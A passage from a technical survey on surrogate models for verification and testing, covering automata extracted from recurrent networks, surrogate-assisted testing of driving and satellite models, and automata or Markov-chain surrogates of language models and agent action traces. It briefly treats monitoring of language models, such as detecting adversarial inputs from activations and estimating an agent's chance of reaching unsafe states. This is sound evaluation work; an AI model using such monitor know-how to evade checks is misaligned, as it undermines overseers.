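The network from the earlier L* example accepts strings in which the number of a's is divisible by three. Suppose the rule is that an accepted string must have fewer than 100 a's. The first hypothesis satisfies the rule, but random sampling soon finds the counterexample "aaa". The second hypothesis, which counts a's in threes, violates the rule, and the shortest forbidden string it accepts is 102 a's. Running the network on that string shows that the network accepts it too. If the sampler stops with probability 0.1 at each step, only about one random string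 in two billion is one that the network wrongly accepts, so random testing alone would almost certainly have missed the failure.

### What the two verdicts guarantee

A reported counterexample is certain to be real, because step 3 has confirmed it. The verdict "property satisfied" has only the probabilistic guarantee stated earlier, which has a short proof. L(R), L(A) and L(H) are the sets of sequences that the network, the rule and the hypothesis accept.

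The procedure gives this verdict only if H obeys the rule, meaning L(H) ⊆ L(A). If the network accepts a sequence that the rule forbids, H must therefore reject it, so L(R) \ L(A) ⊆ L(R) \ L(H), where the backslash means "in the first set but not in the second". A random sequence is thus no more likely to violate the rule in this way than to make the network and H disagree. With the growing sample sizes described earlier, the chance of ever accepting a hypothesis whose disagreement rate is ε or more is at most γ. So with confidence at least 1 − γ, a random sequence violates the rule in this way with probability below ε.

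The proof requires H to accept every sequence that the network accepts. H may also accept sequences that the network rejects, as long as the rule allows them. The proof also assumes that the loop stops, which may not happen if the network's language is not regular.

For comparison, Khmelnitsky and colleagues also ran random testing, with a sample size based on Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far a sample average is likely to be from the true average. Their preprint gives the size as ln(2/ε)/(2γ²), which appears to swap ε and γ. Estimating a failure rate to within ε with confidence 1 − γ takes ln(2/γ)/(2ε²) samples. The swap doesn't affect their experiments, because both values are 0.0005. With ε = 0.001 and γ = 0.05, however, the printed formula gives about 1,500 samples instead of 1.8 million.

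*On the fly Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks through Automata Learning* describes an alternative that learns only the violations. For each sequence, L* checks whether the network accepts it and the rule forbids it. If the resulting DFA accepts anything, the network certainly breaks the rule, because L* creates an accepting state only after finding a real violation. If the DFA accepts nothing, there is an upper bound on the probability of a violation. This approach needs no separate model checker and doesn't require rules to be written in one particular way.

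But until the first violation turns up, the answer to every query is "no", and L* has nothing to learn from. That violation must come from the few strings that L* tries at the start or from sampling. In the example with 100 a's, this method would almost certainly report no violations.

### Results on 30 networks

Khmelnitsky and colleagues compared three methods on 30 recurrent networks and 138 specifications.

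| Method | Average time | Violations found | Average states in the final DFA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing alone | 92 s | 122 | No DFA |
| Extract a DFA, then check it | 444 s | 30 | 319 |
| Check during learning | 21 s | 109 | 26 |

Extracting an automaton before checking it works badly because L* keeps adding states to match every quirk of the network, even those that don't affect the rule. Checking during learning can stop as soon as one hypothesis leads to a real violation by the network.

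Random testing took over four times as long as property-directed verification but found 13 more violations, probably because it used more samples. Plain random testing draws up to 16.6 million, while property-directed verification draws about 16,600 for the first comparison with a hypothesis. If one sequence in 100,000 breaks the rule, 16,600 samples will contain no violation 85% of the time. This is consistent with the guarantee, since such a failure rate is far below ε.

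The networks in this experiment also violated at least 122 of the 138 specifications (88%). On a network that satisfies most of its specifications, property-directed verification would seldom stop early, so its speed advantage over the extract-first method would probably shrink.

### Faulty flows

Khmelnitsky and colleagues look for loops to tell whether a counterexample is a fluke or a sign of a general fault. Suppose the XML network wrongly accepts a document that opens "book", opens "author" and closes "author", but never closes "book". The two "author" tags may bring both the surrogate and the rule's automaton back to the states they were in just after "book" opened. If so, repeating the pair gives documents with any number of "author" pairs, all of which the surrogate accepts and the rule forbids.

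The analyst runs the network on several of these documents. If the network accepts them too, the loop is what Khmelnitsky and colleagues call a faulty flow. They found faulty flows for 81 of the 109 counterexamples. In this example, a faulty flow would suggest that the network loses track of the open "book" tag whenever a complete "author" element follows. The surrogate predicts infinitely many failures, but only those the analyst has tested are certain, because the network may behave differently after many repetitions.

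The journal version, *Analysis of recurrent neural networks via property-directed verification of surrogate models* (Khmelnitsky, Neider and colleagues, 2022), also uses the method to check robustness. The same method applies because all sequences within a few changed symbols of a given sequence form a finite set, so a DFA can describe a rule about them.

### Searching when each test is slow

Property-directed verification runs the network thousands of times, which is too many if each run is a simulated drive of several minutes. Surrogate-assisted testing is a way to find failures with far fewer runs:

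1. Run the system on a few sampled tests and record the safety margin of each.
2. Fit a cheap model that predicts the margin from the test's parameters, such as speeds and distances.
3. Search the cheap model for tests with the lowest predicted margin.
4. Run the system on those tests. A negative margin is a failure.
5. Add the new results to the data, refit the model and return to step 3 until the time runs out.

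Because step 4 runs the system itself, an unfaithful surrogate can't create a false failure, but it can waste runs. Suppose 1% of tests fail and each takes ten minutes. Random testing then needs about 100 runs, or 17 hours, to find a failure. If one in five of the tests the surrogate flags is a real failure, finding one takes about five runs, or 50 minutes. If fewer than one in 100 are real, the surrogate is worse than random testing.

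If the surrogate wrongly predicts a large margin in some region, the search never goes there, so an unsuccessful search is weak evidence that the system is safe.

*Reflections on Surrogate-Assisted Search-Based Testing* (Nejati, Sorokin and colleagues, 2023) reviews 14 methods of this kind. Eight use the surrogate to predict the margin, as above. Three use it to pick out promising regions for new tests, and three use it to choose which tests to keep. Twelve refit the surrogate as results come in.

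### ARIsTEO and the satellite

Menghi, Nejati and colleagues (2019), in *Approximation-Refinement Testing of Compute-Intensive Cyber-Physical Models*, built a tool called ARIsTEO and tried it on a model of a satellite. Simulating 24 hours takes about an hour and a half. The satellite's orientation must stay within 2 degrees of the target while the temperatures of four components vary. The model is ordinary engineering software with no neural network in it, but the method needs only inputs and outputs.

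ARIsTEO fits its first surrogate to a single simulation, which is enough because one run contains about 2.8 million time steps. The simplest surrogates predict the next output as a weighted sum of the last few outputs and inputs, with the weights fitted to the data. An existing tool, S-TaLiRo, then searches the surrogate for a failure. ARIsTEO replays any failure it finds on the satellite model and, if the satellite model does not fail, adds that run to the data and refits the surrogate. This is the same cycle as the refinement of merged neurons, except that the fitted surrogate only approximates the satellite model and does not bound its outputs.

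On three versions of the orientation requirement and two temperature ranges, ARIsTEO found a violation on its first attempt every time, in about four hours. S-TaLiRo on its own found no violation in four hours for the two strictest cases of failure. It could run the satellite model only two or three times in that period, so this is weak evidence of what it would find with more time.

A full comparison on the satellite would have taken about 50 years of computing. Menghi and colleagues therefore used five faster models and gave each tool the number of attempts it would have had on the satellite if all the tools had run for the same amount of time. The table shows the tools' success rates, averaged over six budgets with 100 runs at each.

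| Model | Runs in which ARIsTEO found a violation | Runs in which S-TaLiRo found one |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic transmission | 95% | 8% |
| Engine fuel control | 100% | 85% |
| Health-care model | 31% | 12% |
| Smart-home model 1 | 6% | 6% |
| Smart-home model 2 | 7% | 8% |

The success rate doubled, from about 24% of runs to 48%. Menghi and colleagues summarise this as 23.9% more violations, which is the difference in percentage points. Most of the gain comes from the transmission model, and the two smart-home models show none. Menghi and colleagues note that the smart-home models have more outputs and shorter simulations, which makes an accurate surrogate harder to fit. The average estimated time per run fell from about 25 hours to 19.

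### SAMOTA and the driving system

Ul Haq, Shin and Briand (2022), in *Efficient Online Testing for DNN-Enabled Systems using Surrogate-Assisted and Many-Objective Optimization*, tested Pylot, a driving system that contains several neural networks. They looked for violations of six requirements, such as staying in the lane and avoiding pedestrians. One simulated drive takes 5 to 10 minutes.

The SAMOTA method fits three kinds of regression model for each requirement and averages their predictions, giving more weight to the more accurate models. It measures uncertainty as the largest gap between any two models' predictions. For each requirement that no drive has yet violated, SAMOTA searches the surrogate and then simulates two drives, the one with the worst predicted violation and the one with the most uncertain prediction. The second drive's result corrects the surrogate where it is least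 reliable, even if the drive turns out to be safe.

A second phase searches the promising areas more closely. It takes the worst 20% of drives so far, groups similar ones and fits a separate surrogate to each group. In a separate test, this worked significantly better than fitting one surrogate to all of them, because dissimilar drives distort each other's predictions.

Ul Haq and colleagues ran each method 20 times for two hours and scored each run by how many of the six requirements it violated. A randomly chosen SAMOTA run had about a 75% chance of beating a randomly chosen run of MOSA, a search algorithm without surrogates, counting ties as half. MOSA was not significantly better than random testing, because it completed only about five rounds of improvement in two hours. SAMOTA completed more than 800 in the same time, nearly all of them on surrogates.

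The surrogates need data before they help. For the first 40 minutes, SAMOTA was slower than MOSA unless it started with a database of earlier drives. The advantage from the database disappeared after about 80 minutes. Simulating the database's 587 drives would take at least 49 hours, so the database is useful only if earlier testing has already produced it.

SAMOTA also needs tests that can be described with a few parameters. *Many-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of DNN-Enabled Systems* (2022) excludes it from a comparison where each test is a sequence of up to 2,500 actions, arguing that no surrogate could realistically be accurate for such long inputs.

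### A driving study that adds a guarantee

The same loop can produce a guarantee if the analyst also measures the surrogate's error. Li, Qin and colleagues (2022) did this for the driving system LAV in *Safety Analysis of Autonomous Driving Systems Based on Model Learning*. They tested LAV in five simulated traffic situations, with two versions of each. They based the safety margin on the shortest distance to the other road user during the drive, which had to be at least 0.1 metres.

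Their surrogate is a small ReLU network that predicts this distance from parameters such as speeds, starting distances and weather. It learns from 900 random drives, and each of ten further rounds adds 40 random drives and 10 for which its prediction is unusually high or low. λ is the surrogate's largest error on a random sample of drives. A neural network verifier then checks whether the predicted distance minus λ is at least 0.1 metres for every combination of parameters. If so, the real distance is safe with probability at least 1 − ε, as with Fan and colleagues' surrogates.

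Li and colleagues chose ε = 0.01 and a confidence of 99.9%, for which their formula requires 1,582 drives. The earlier e^(−εN) bound requires only 691, because λ is too small only if none of the sampled drives has an error in the worst 1%. With either formula, the sampled drives must be separate from the training drives.

The verifier proved three of the ten cases safe. The other seven are not confirmed failures, because Li and colleagues report the surrogate's lowest prediction but no replay in the simulator. In one emergency-braking case, the check is inconclusive because the lowest predicted distance, 5.5 metres, is smaller than λ, which is 6.9 metres.

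In a case where another car runs a red light, the lowest predicted distance is −5.8 metres and λ is 4.7 metres. If the true distance can't be negative, the surrogate's error at that point is larger than λ. The guarantee allows for this on up to 1% of drives. But a search for the lowest prediction is likely to find those drives, because the surrogate's error can make the predicted distance far too low. An analyst who skipped the replay could mistake such an error for a serious failure of the system.

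A large error can also reveal a fault in the system being tested. When the car followed a pedestrian, λ was at first 13.4 metres. Li and colleagues examined the outliers and found that LAV sometimes stops in the middle of the road for no reason. This happened in 1 of 3,000 drives in the pedestrian situation and 26 of 3,000 in the red-light situation. They discarded the abnormal drives and retrained the surrogate, and λ fell to 0.7 metres. The "safe" verdict for following a pedestrian therefore does not cover drives with this fault.

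For the cases that fail verification, Li and colleagues divide the ranges of two parameters into a 20 × 20 grid and compute the lowest predicted distance in each cell. For instance, when a car cuts in ahead of LAV, the predicted danger is greatest if that car is slow and the starting distance is short. The resulting maps leave out λ, so they show where to test next but do not certify any cell.

### Replications and a newer comparison

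Nejati and colleagues repeated one of their group's earlier experiments on a different system. The experiment tested a search method that fits decision trees to the results so far and concentrates on the branches where failures are common. In the original study of an emergency-braking system, the method found 731 failures, against 411 for the same search without trees. In the replication on a self-parking car, it found 1,733 against 639. The trees also spread the search results more evenly in the original study, but not in the replication.

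These counts treat two failures as distinct if they differ in any input value, so moving a pedestrian by a few centimetres counts as a new failure. Some of the original failures were invalid, such as those where a pedestrian walked into the side of the car. Nejati and colleagues changed the margin in the replication so that it no longer rewards these.

They also reviewed three years in which ARIsTEO took part in ARCH, an annual competition for testing tools. Most results were stable, but a few changed completely. In 2020, one rule had a subtraction the wrong way round, and all 50 attempts broke it, but none did after the correction. In 2021, all 50 attempts broke a rule for a neural network controller, but the team had used the wrong input range. With the right range in 2022, none of ten attempts broke it. Each of these failures was a real run of the original model. Replay catches mistakes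 in the surrogate, but not in the rule or the allowed inputs.

*SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, November 2026) compared surrogate-assisted testing with an approach that chooses between two simulators. One simulator models sensors and physics in detail. The other takes less compute, gives the driving system exact positions and simplifies the vehicle's motion. The approach trains a classifier to predict whether both simulators would give the same pass or fail result. It uses the simpler simulator if the same result is likely and the detailed one otherwise.

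The table gives the average number of failures that the compute-intensive simulator confirmed per run. The percentage in brackets is coverage. To measure it, Sorokin and colleagues grouped similar failures from all the methods and calculated the share of groups that each method reached.

| Scenario and time per run | Expensive simulator only | Surrogate | SimFusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency braking, 3 hours | 76 (60%) | 164 (11%) | 247 (94%) |
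| Car cutting in, 2.5 hours | 129 (83%) | 88 (17%) | 177 (100%) |
| Highway lane change, 6 hours | 16 (77%) | 37 (55%) | 44 (88%) |

Searching with the surrogate found more failures than searching with the slower simulator alone in two of the three scenarios, but fewer kinds of failure in all three. In emergency braking, it found twice as many failures but covered only 11% of the failure groups. The search probably kept returning to a region where the surrogate already predicted failures.

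The search also skips the simulator and accepts this surrogate's prediction when the predicted margin, plus or minus the surrogate's average error, lies entirely on one side of the limit. Accepting a wrong "pass" removes a real failure from the search. This may explain why the surrogate did worst in the cutting-in scenario, where it found fewer failures than the slow simulator despite evaluating 825 tests per run, compared with the simulator's 320. Wrong "fail" predictions did not inflate the failure count, because Sorokin and colleagues reran every reported failure in the slow simulator.

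SimFusion's classifier needs training data from both simulators, which took 7.4 hours to collect for the driving system in the first two scenarios. Spreading this time over six runs raises SimFusion's average time per failure from 44 to 62 seconds, compared with 99 seconds for the surrogate including its own training. SimFusion also misses failures. Sorokin and colleagues took a sample of tests that had been run only in the faster simulator and had passed, and reran them in the slower one, where 20% of those in the emergency-braking scenario failed.

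## Modelling the text a large language model generates

A large language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It bases each new token on its context, the limited number of tokens it can read at once. *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues, 2024) shows that such a model is itself a finite Markov chain. Each state is a possible context, and each transition adds one token with the probability the model gives it. Once the context is full, each transition also removes the oldest token.

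With two tokens, 0 and 1, and a context of three tokens, the chain has 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 states. From 101 it can move only to 010 or 011. GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has 50,257 tokens and a context of 1,024, so its chain has about 10^4,814 states. This chain matches GPT-2 exactly, but building it would mean running GPT-2 on every text that fits in its context, because each run gives the transitions out of only one state.

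Zekri and colleagues also prove that the chain settles into one long-run distribution, whatever the prompt. Their toy model with 14 states took about 300 steps. For GPT-2 the result has no practical use, because the proven convergence speed depends on the smallest probability of getting from any full context to any other in 1,024 steps. From any one context, these probabilities add up to 1 over about 10^4,814 contexts, so the smallest is at most 10^−4,814. The paper's illustration of convergence sets this probability to 10^−6.

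An n-gram model shrinks the chain by shortening the context. But with GPT-2's vocabulary, even five tokens of context allow 3 × 10^23 combinations, and the surrogate can't use any earlier tokens.

### Restricting what the model may write

A PDFA of a language model can be small if the model's output is restricted. In *Analyzing Constrained LLM Through PDFA-Learning*, Carrasco, Mayr and colleagues (2024) pair GPT-2 with a guide, a finite automaton that lists the symbols allowed at each point. They set the probability of every other symbol to zero, sometimes keep only the few most likely allowed symbols, and rescale the remaining probabilities to add up to 1. They then learn a PDFA of the constrained model by querying it, using the quantisation method described earlier.

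The zero probabilities require a change to the algorithm. The earlier version compares prefixes after every continuation, while the new version skips continuations that the guide forbids. On random probabilistic deterministic finite automata (PDFAs) with about 1,000 states, the new version was about 24 times faster.

Removing unlikely symbols can also change whether the text ever ends. In one of Carrasco and colleagues' examples, 70% of sequences start with "b", after which the end symbol is the least likely of the three symbols. If the model keeps only the two most likely symbols, it can never generate the end symbol in those sequences, so 70% of runs go on forever.

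Carrasco and colleagues first tested GPT-2 for gender bias. The guide allowed "The man was trained in" or "The woman was trained in", followed by one of ten fields such as medicine or art. They kept the two most likely fields and ran the test with two settings of the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. One setting puts a space before each word and the other doesn't.

| Start of the sentence | With the space | Without the space |
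|---|---|---|
| The man was trained in | medicine 0.57, engineering 0.43 | art 0.72, math 0.28 |
| The woman was trained in | medicine 0.65, business 0.35 | art 0.80, engineering 0.20 |

The tokenizer made more difference than gender did. With the space, "medicine" is a single token, but without it the word becomes "med", "ic" and "ine", and its probability is the product of three token probabilities. The second setting also appears to give GPT-2 text in which words run together, as in "trained inmedicine", so the first column is probably the better guide to ordinary English. Even that column gives only shares of the top two fields, so engineering could have come a close third for women without the table showing it.

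The second test measured fidelity. Carrasco and colleagues had GPT-2 generate numbers between 0 and 1 using only the ten digits, and learned a PDFA with a 30-second time limit. They drew 10,000 numbers from each model and found no difference between the two samples with any of the standard statistical tests they used. One of these, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, uses the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. Its p-value of 0.86 corresponds to a gap of less than one percentage point.

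The match was worse when the guide allowed all 994 of GPT-2's numeric tokens, many of which contain several digits. The learner probably used its full limit of 300 seconds, since learning and sampling together took 308. A test that divided the numbers into ten ranges, which mostly depends on the first digit after the decimal point, again found no difference (p = 0.76). With 20 ranges the p-values were extremely small, so the PDFA roughly matched the distribution of the first digit but not those of later digits. The larger alphabet slows learning because the learner must work out where up to 994 transitions from each state lead.

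### Following only the likely continuations

Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs*, allow any token but follow only the most likely ones. PCTL is a logic for querying the probability of events during a run. Their tool, LLMCHECKER, starts from a prompt and takes the most likely next tokens until their probabilities add up to a threshold α, or until it has k of them. It sends the remaining probability to a terminal state and repeats the step for each token it kept, up to a set length.

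Suppose α is 0.8 and the most likely tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.25 and 0.1. LLMCHECKER keeps these three, which add up to 0.85, and assigns the remaining 0.15 to the terminal state. This works best when a few tokens account for most of the probability. On 153 prompts, the three most likely tokens of the language model Gemma accounted for more than 90% of it on average.

Each remaining state is a piece of text, and a separate program scores it, for example for sentiment or for male and female words. The model checker Storm then computes how likely the model is to reach a text with a given score. The table shows some results for outputs of four or five tokens.

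| Prompt | Event | Model | States | Probability found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The player won because | Leans male | Mistral-7B | 255,085 | 0.0365 |
| The player won because | Leans female | Mistral-7B | 260,351 | 0.0030 |
| Opening words of the novel *Lolita* | Over 90% similar to the original | Gemma-7B | 1,823 | 0.33 |
| Opening words of the novel *Lolita* | Over 90% similar to the original | Gemma-2B | 1,843 | 0.06 |
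| The exam was | Positive sentiment | Gemma-7B | 185 | 0.10 |
| The exam was | Positive sentiment | Llama-2-7b | 690 | 0.01 |

These probabilities are lower limits, because the event may also happen in the text that LLMCHECKER left out. If each step keeps 80% of the probability, only 0.8^5, or 33%, remains after five tokens. The true probability that Mistral's text leans male could be anything from 0.0365 to about 0.7, so the comparison with female words is inconclusive. A lower limit is more useful for showing that a fault exists. For example, Gemma-7B comes close to the novel's text at least a third of the time, whatever the omitted text contains.

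Adding up the leftover probability would also give an upper limit, but Gross and colleagues don't report it. They test the effect of k, the maximum number of tokens per step, on Gemma-2B. With α at 0.9, reducing k from almost no limit to nine shrank the tree from 9,637 states to 499 and lowered the probability of text that leans male from 0.005 to 0.004.

Storm took about seven hours on the larger Mistral tree. No two texts merge in the tree, so the answer is the sum of the probabilities of the matching branches, which a program could add up while building the tree. Sampling is a strong alternative. Judging from the published counts of states and transitions, building that tree took about 20,000 runs of Mistral. The same number of runs would produce 4,000 random continuations of five tokens, enough to estimate the unrestricted probability to within about 0.02 with 95% confidence.

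Each result also covers only one prompt. Replacing "player" with "athlete" or "champ" made male-leaning text considerably more likely than replacing it with "contestant" or "jock" did.

### From attention to a weighted automaton

A weighted automaton can assign a number to texts of any length with a fixed set of states. Agarwal and colleagues try to derive one from the transformer's own equations, for a single attention layer without position information. The layer computes a key k_i and a value v_i for each token i, and a query q_n for the last token. Its output is a weighted average of the values:

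h_n = Σ v_i·exp(q_n·k_i) / Σ exp(q_n·k_i).

They rewrite this weighted average as a recurrent network that reads one token at a time and keeps the total weight and the average so far. If the total is 3, the average is 2, and the next token has weight 1 and value 6, the new total is 4 and the new average is (3·2 + 1·6)/4 = 3. The printed construction then divides by the total again, which would give 0.75, and leaving out that second division corrects the error.

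A more serious problem is that every weight depends on q_n, which comes from the last token. The recurrent network would need the last token before reading the first, so the construction gives a different network for each last token. For this simple layer, one network could run a copy of the calculation for every possible last token and pick the right copy at the end, which takes 50,257 copies with GPT-2's vocabulary. If the layer also uses positions, the number of copies grows with the length of the text. Running copies no longer works in a deeper layer, because the query depends on the whole text so far.

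Even the repaired network is not a weighted automaton, because it divides by the total weight. Suppose all weights are equal, "a" has value 1 and "b" has value 0, so that the output is the share of a's. For i a's followed by j b's, it is i/(i + j). Part of the Hankel matrix then looks like this:

| Prefix | Suffix b | Suffix bb | Suffix bbb |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| aa | 2/3 | 1/2 | 2/5 |
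| aaa | 3/4 | 3/5 | 1/2 |

No row is a linear combination of the others, and this stays true however many rows and columns are added. The rank is therefore infinite, so no weighted automaton with finitely many states computes even this simple average exactly.

Agarwal and colleagues claim only an approximation, which they get by spectral learning on strings of up to θ tokens. Spectral learning uses only the outputs on those strings, so they could query the transformer directly and leave out the recurrent network.

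The computation required grows exponentially with θ. With GPT-2's vocabulary, θ = 2 already gives about 2.5 billion strings and a Hankel matrix with 6 × 10^18 cells. Agarwal and colleagues cite such computational demands as their reason for running no experiments. They also propose a statistical test of whether a model's texts follow a given weighted automaton, but the number of samples it needs grows almost as fast as the number of strings and is on the order of 100 million for two tokens.

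### Why logarithms help

A small weighted automaton can be accurate only if the matrix of the model's probabilities, with a row for each text and a column for each continuation, is close to low rank. Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank*, argue that it isn't. Among randomly chosen texts, a long continuation that is plausible after one is almost impossible after the others, so the rows hardly overlap and no row is close to a combination of the rest.

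The same argument applies to hidden Markov models, in which an unseen Markov chain moves between states and each state produces tokens with fixed probabilities. With d hidden states, the rank is at most d, so the number of states must grow with the number of texts the surrogate has to distinguish.

Using logarithms of the probabilities can make the rank much smaller. Suppose a model reads 20 random bits and then repeats them, with a small chance of error at each bit. All 2^20 possible prompts have linearly independent rows of probabilities, so a hidden Markov model needs more than a million states. But the logit of the next bit, its score before the model turns scores into probabilities, is c if the bit being copied is 1 and −c if it is 0. Twenty numbers, one for each bit of the prompt, determine every logit, so the matrix of logits has rank 20.

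### Measuring the logit rank

Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, measured this rank for real language models. Their logit matrix has a row for each history h, such as a prompt, and a column for each pair of a future f and a token z. The entry is

log P(z | h, f) − the average of log P(z′ | h, f) over all tokens z′,

where P(z | h, f) is the probability that z comes next after h followed by f. With only two tokens of probability 0.8 and 0.2, the entries are about 0.69 and −0.69.

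A language model computes the logits for a single next token from an internal vector of fixed size, so their rank was already known to be limited. That limit doesn't apply once the columns include longer futures, so the measurement is informative.

The experiments used up to 10,000 histories and 10,000 futures from Wikipedia and kept the 50 most likely tokens for each future. The five trained models had between 1 and 7 billion weights, and one of them, Mamba, is not a transformer. For each trained model, the singular values fell roughly as a power law, with the i-th proportional to i^−α. The exponent α was about 0.536 for OLMo-7b, an openly published model, and 0.374 for an untrained copy of the smaller OLMo-1b.

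If the power law continues to hold as matrices grow and α is above ½, some fixed rank is enough for any chosen relative error. If α is below ½, the required rank grows in proportion to the size of the matrix. The fitted α of 0.536 is only just above ½, so the relative error shrinks as r^−0.036, where r is the rank, and halving it takes a rank more than 200 million times as large. Golowich and colleagues also mention that the fitted α tends to fall slightly as the matrix grows, and a small further fall would take it below ½.

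These errors are averages over logits, including those of unlikely tokens, so Golowich and colleagues also measured the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between next-token distributions. It also fell steadily as the rank increased from 5 to 500, and matrices of different sizes gave similar curves. Their results are good evidence that trained language models have much more of this structure than untrained ones, but they don't show that a low-rank surrogate can be made accurate enough for verification.

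### Continuing one prompt with the outputs of others

If the matrix is close to low rank, the row for one prompt is roughly a combination of other rows. Golowich and colleagues used this to generate text with a procedure called LINGEN:

1. Choose a target prompt and a large set of other histories.
2. Find coefficients that make the weighted sum of the other histories' rows match the target's row as closely as possible.
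3. Run the model on each of the other histories and add up their next-token logits with those coefficients.
4. Turn the sum into probabilities, sample a token, append it to every history and return to step 3.

For example, one history might give the logits 1 and −1 for "yes" and "no", and another 0.5 and −0.5. With coefficients 2 and −1, the sums are 1.5 and −1.5, so LINGEN chooses "yes" with probability 0.95.

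LINGEN was tested on OLMo-1b with 40,000 histories and 50 target prompts, generating five 15-token continuations for each prompt. In a harder version of the test, the tokens were shuffled among all the histories, which made the histories nonsensical. The continuations still used information from the target prompt. For example, given the start of an article about a radio station in Oklahoma, LINGEN described the station's owner or its broadcasts.

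One experiment compared LINGEN with three baselines by measuring KL divergence from OLMo-1b's own predictions. The baselines were OLMo-1b limited to the last five tokens (an n-gram model with n = 6), an earlier version of OLMo-1b from the end of its first training stage, and LINGEN with coefficients fitted only to the first next token. LINGEN had the lowest total divergence, even with nonsense histories. The version fitted only to the first next token did well on that token but much worse on later ones, so the longer futures in the logit matrix matter.

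LINGEN is not yet a surrogate in the usual sense, because it runs the original model at every step. Generating 15 tokens takes 600,000 runs of OLMo-1b instead of 15. The input to each run also includes the tokens generated so far, which Golowich and colleagues believe is why accuracy improves later in the text. Step 3 never uses the target prompt, but step 2 found the coefficients by querying the model on that prompt followed by each of about 10,000 different futures.

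### The equivalent recurrent model

A model with exactly low logit rank can be written as a simple standalone model called an input-switched affine network (ISAN). An ISAN keeps a state x of d numbers. To generate a token, it multiplies x by a matrix B to get the logits, turns them into probabilities and samples a token z. It then replaces x with A_z·x, where A_z is the matrix for that token. Golowich and colleagues prove that a language model over texts of fixed length can be written as an ISAN with a state of d numbers exactly when the language model's logit matrix has rank at most d at every division of the text into history and future. The matrices in this ISAN may differ from one position to the next.

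An ISAN updates its state as a weighted automaton does, with one matrix per symbol, but it produces logits instead of probabilities, which is why it can copy 20 bits with a state of about 20 numbers. However, its state can take any real values, so an analyst can't list the states and pass them to an ordinary model checker.

The surrogate may also be large. OLMo's vocabulary has about 100,000 tokens, and with d = 500 each token's matrix has 250,000 entries. The matrices for a single position would therefore hold about 25 billion numbers, more than three times the number of weights in OLMo-7b. A practical surrogate would need to compress the matrices or share them between tokens.

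### Learning the model from queries

Random samples aren't enough to learn an ISAN efficiently. Even a model of logit rank 2 can encode a noisy parity, a rule that outputs whether the number of 1s in certain secret positions is odd but is sometimes wrong. Researchers widely believe that no efficient algorithm can learn noisy parities from random samples. Golowich and colleagues therefore let the learner choose any text and see the logits for the next token.

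The algorithm resembles L*. It keeps a set of histories and a set of futures, and expresses the rows of new histories as combinations of the rows it already has. It then tests those combinations on random texts. If a combination fails on some future, that future becomes a new column and the process starts again. Each new column adds a direction that the earlier columns missed, and a model of rank d has only about d such directions at each position.

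The algorithm solves for the coefficients at all positions together, with a limit on their size, because updating them one token at a time could make both them and any errors grow exponentially with the length of the text.

The theorem covers texts of length T with a vocabulary of |Σ| tokens. If the model's logits are close enough to those of a rank-d model, the learner produces a model whose total variation distance from the original is small, in time polynomial in d, |Σ| and T. For a model of exact rank d, a distance of at most ε takes on the order of

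T^13·d^4·|Σ|/ε^4

queries, leaving out logarithmic factors. With T = 15, d = 500, |Σ| = 100,000 and ε = 0.1, that is about 10^35. This is an upper limit from the proof, and the algorithm may need far fewer queries in practice.

The requirement that the logits be close enough is harder to meet. The proof needs the average error to fall with the rank d as d^−C, for some large constant C. Golowich and colleagues measured an error on OLMo2-1b that falls as about d^−0.1, so halving it takes about 1,000 times the rank. The theorem therefore does not apply to the language models they measured. The average also has to cover unnatural texts, which join the start of one text to a later part of another with a random token in between.

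A simplified version of the algorithm was run on TinyStories-8M, a model with 8 million weights that writes children's stories. The learned model had rank 4,000 and produced readable but clumsy openings, such as "there was a big house, where a family lived in the house". Readable text is weak evidence that a surrogate matches the original model, since it can generate plausible sentences with the wrong probabilities.

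### A Markov chain for detecting abnormal text

*LUNA* instead uses a surrogate to detect when a language model is behaving badly. It builds a Markov chain or a hidden Markov model from the language model's internal activations, much as the earlier methods do for recurrent networks. It then scores each state by how well the language model behaved in that state, for example whether its answers were true. When new text comes in, the scores along its path through the surrogate indicate whether something is wrong.

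The experiments covered three language models, seven datasets and 180 combinations of settings. They tested the detection of false answers, inputs in an unusual style (such as modern English rewritten to sound like Shakespeare) and adversarial inputs, which someone has altered slightly to cause a mistake. The best result reported was an area under the ROC curve (AUC) of 0.83 for adversarial inputs, meaning that a random adversarial input had an 83% chance of looking more abnormal than a random normal one. The settings had a large effect on performance.

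An AUC of 0.83 still allows many false alarms. If the scores of adversarial and normal inputs follow bell curves of equal width, a detector that catches 75% of adversarial inputs also flags 25% of normal ones. If one input in 100 is adversarial, only about 3% of the inputs it flags are adversarial.

A chain can be useful for detection without predicting the next token well. *LUNA* compares 12 measures of the surrogate's quality and finds that they relate to detection performance in different ways, so an analyst can't assume that the chain with the best fit is the best detector. The method also needs the language model's activations for every new text, so the chain can't replace the model.

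## Modelling the actions of a language model agent

A language model agent is a program in which a language model works on a task by choosing actions, such as running a command or looking up an order, and reads each result before choosing the next action. The agent's text is as hard to model as any other language model output, but its actions can be much simpler. An analyst can replace each step of a run with a label such as "logged in" or "file deleted", which reduces the run to a short sequence drawn from a small set of labels. *Automata from Agent Traces* (Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) covers twelve collections of recorded runs, each with only 6 to 42 kinds of action. The labelling is often automatic, because many agents log the name of every tool they call.

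The labels also discard information. If "file deleted" covers both deleting a temporary file and deleting a customer database, no model built on the labels can distinguish the two.

### A small error per step

The simplest Markov chain of an agent has one working state and two end states. Suppose each step ends in success with probability 0.08, ends in an unsafe state with probability 0.02, and otherwise continues. The chance of reaching the unsafe state is 0.02/(0.08 + 0.02) = 0.2. If the two probabilities are 0.07 and 0.03 instead, the chance is 0.3. An error of one percentage point per step changes the result by ten points because the average run has ten steps. If runs averaged 100 steps, an error per step would be multiplied by about 100.

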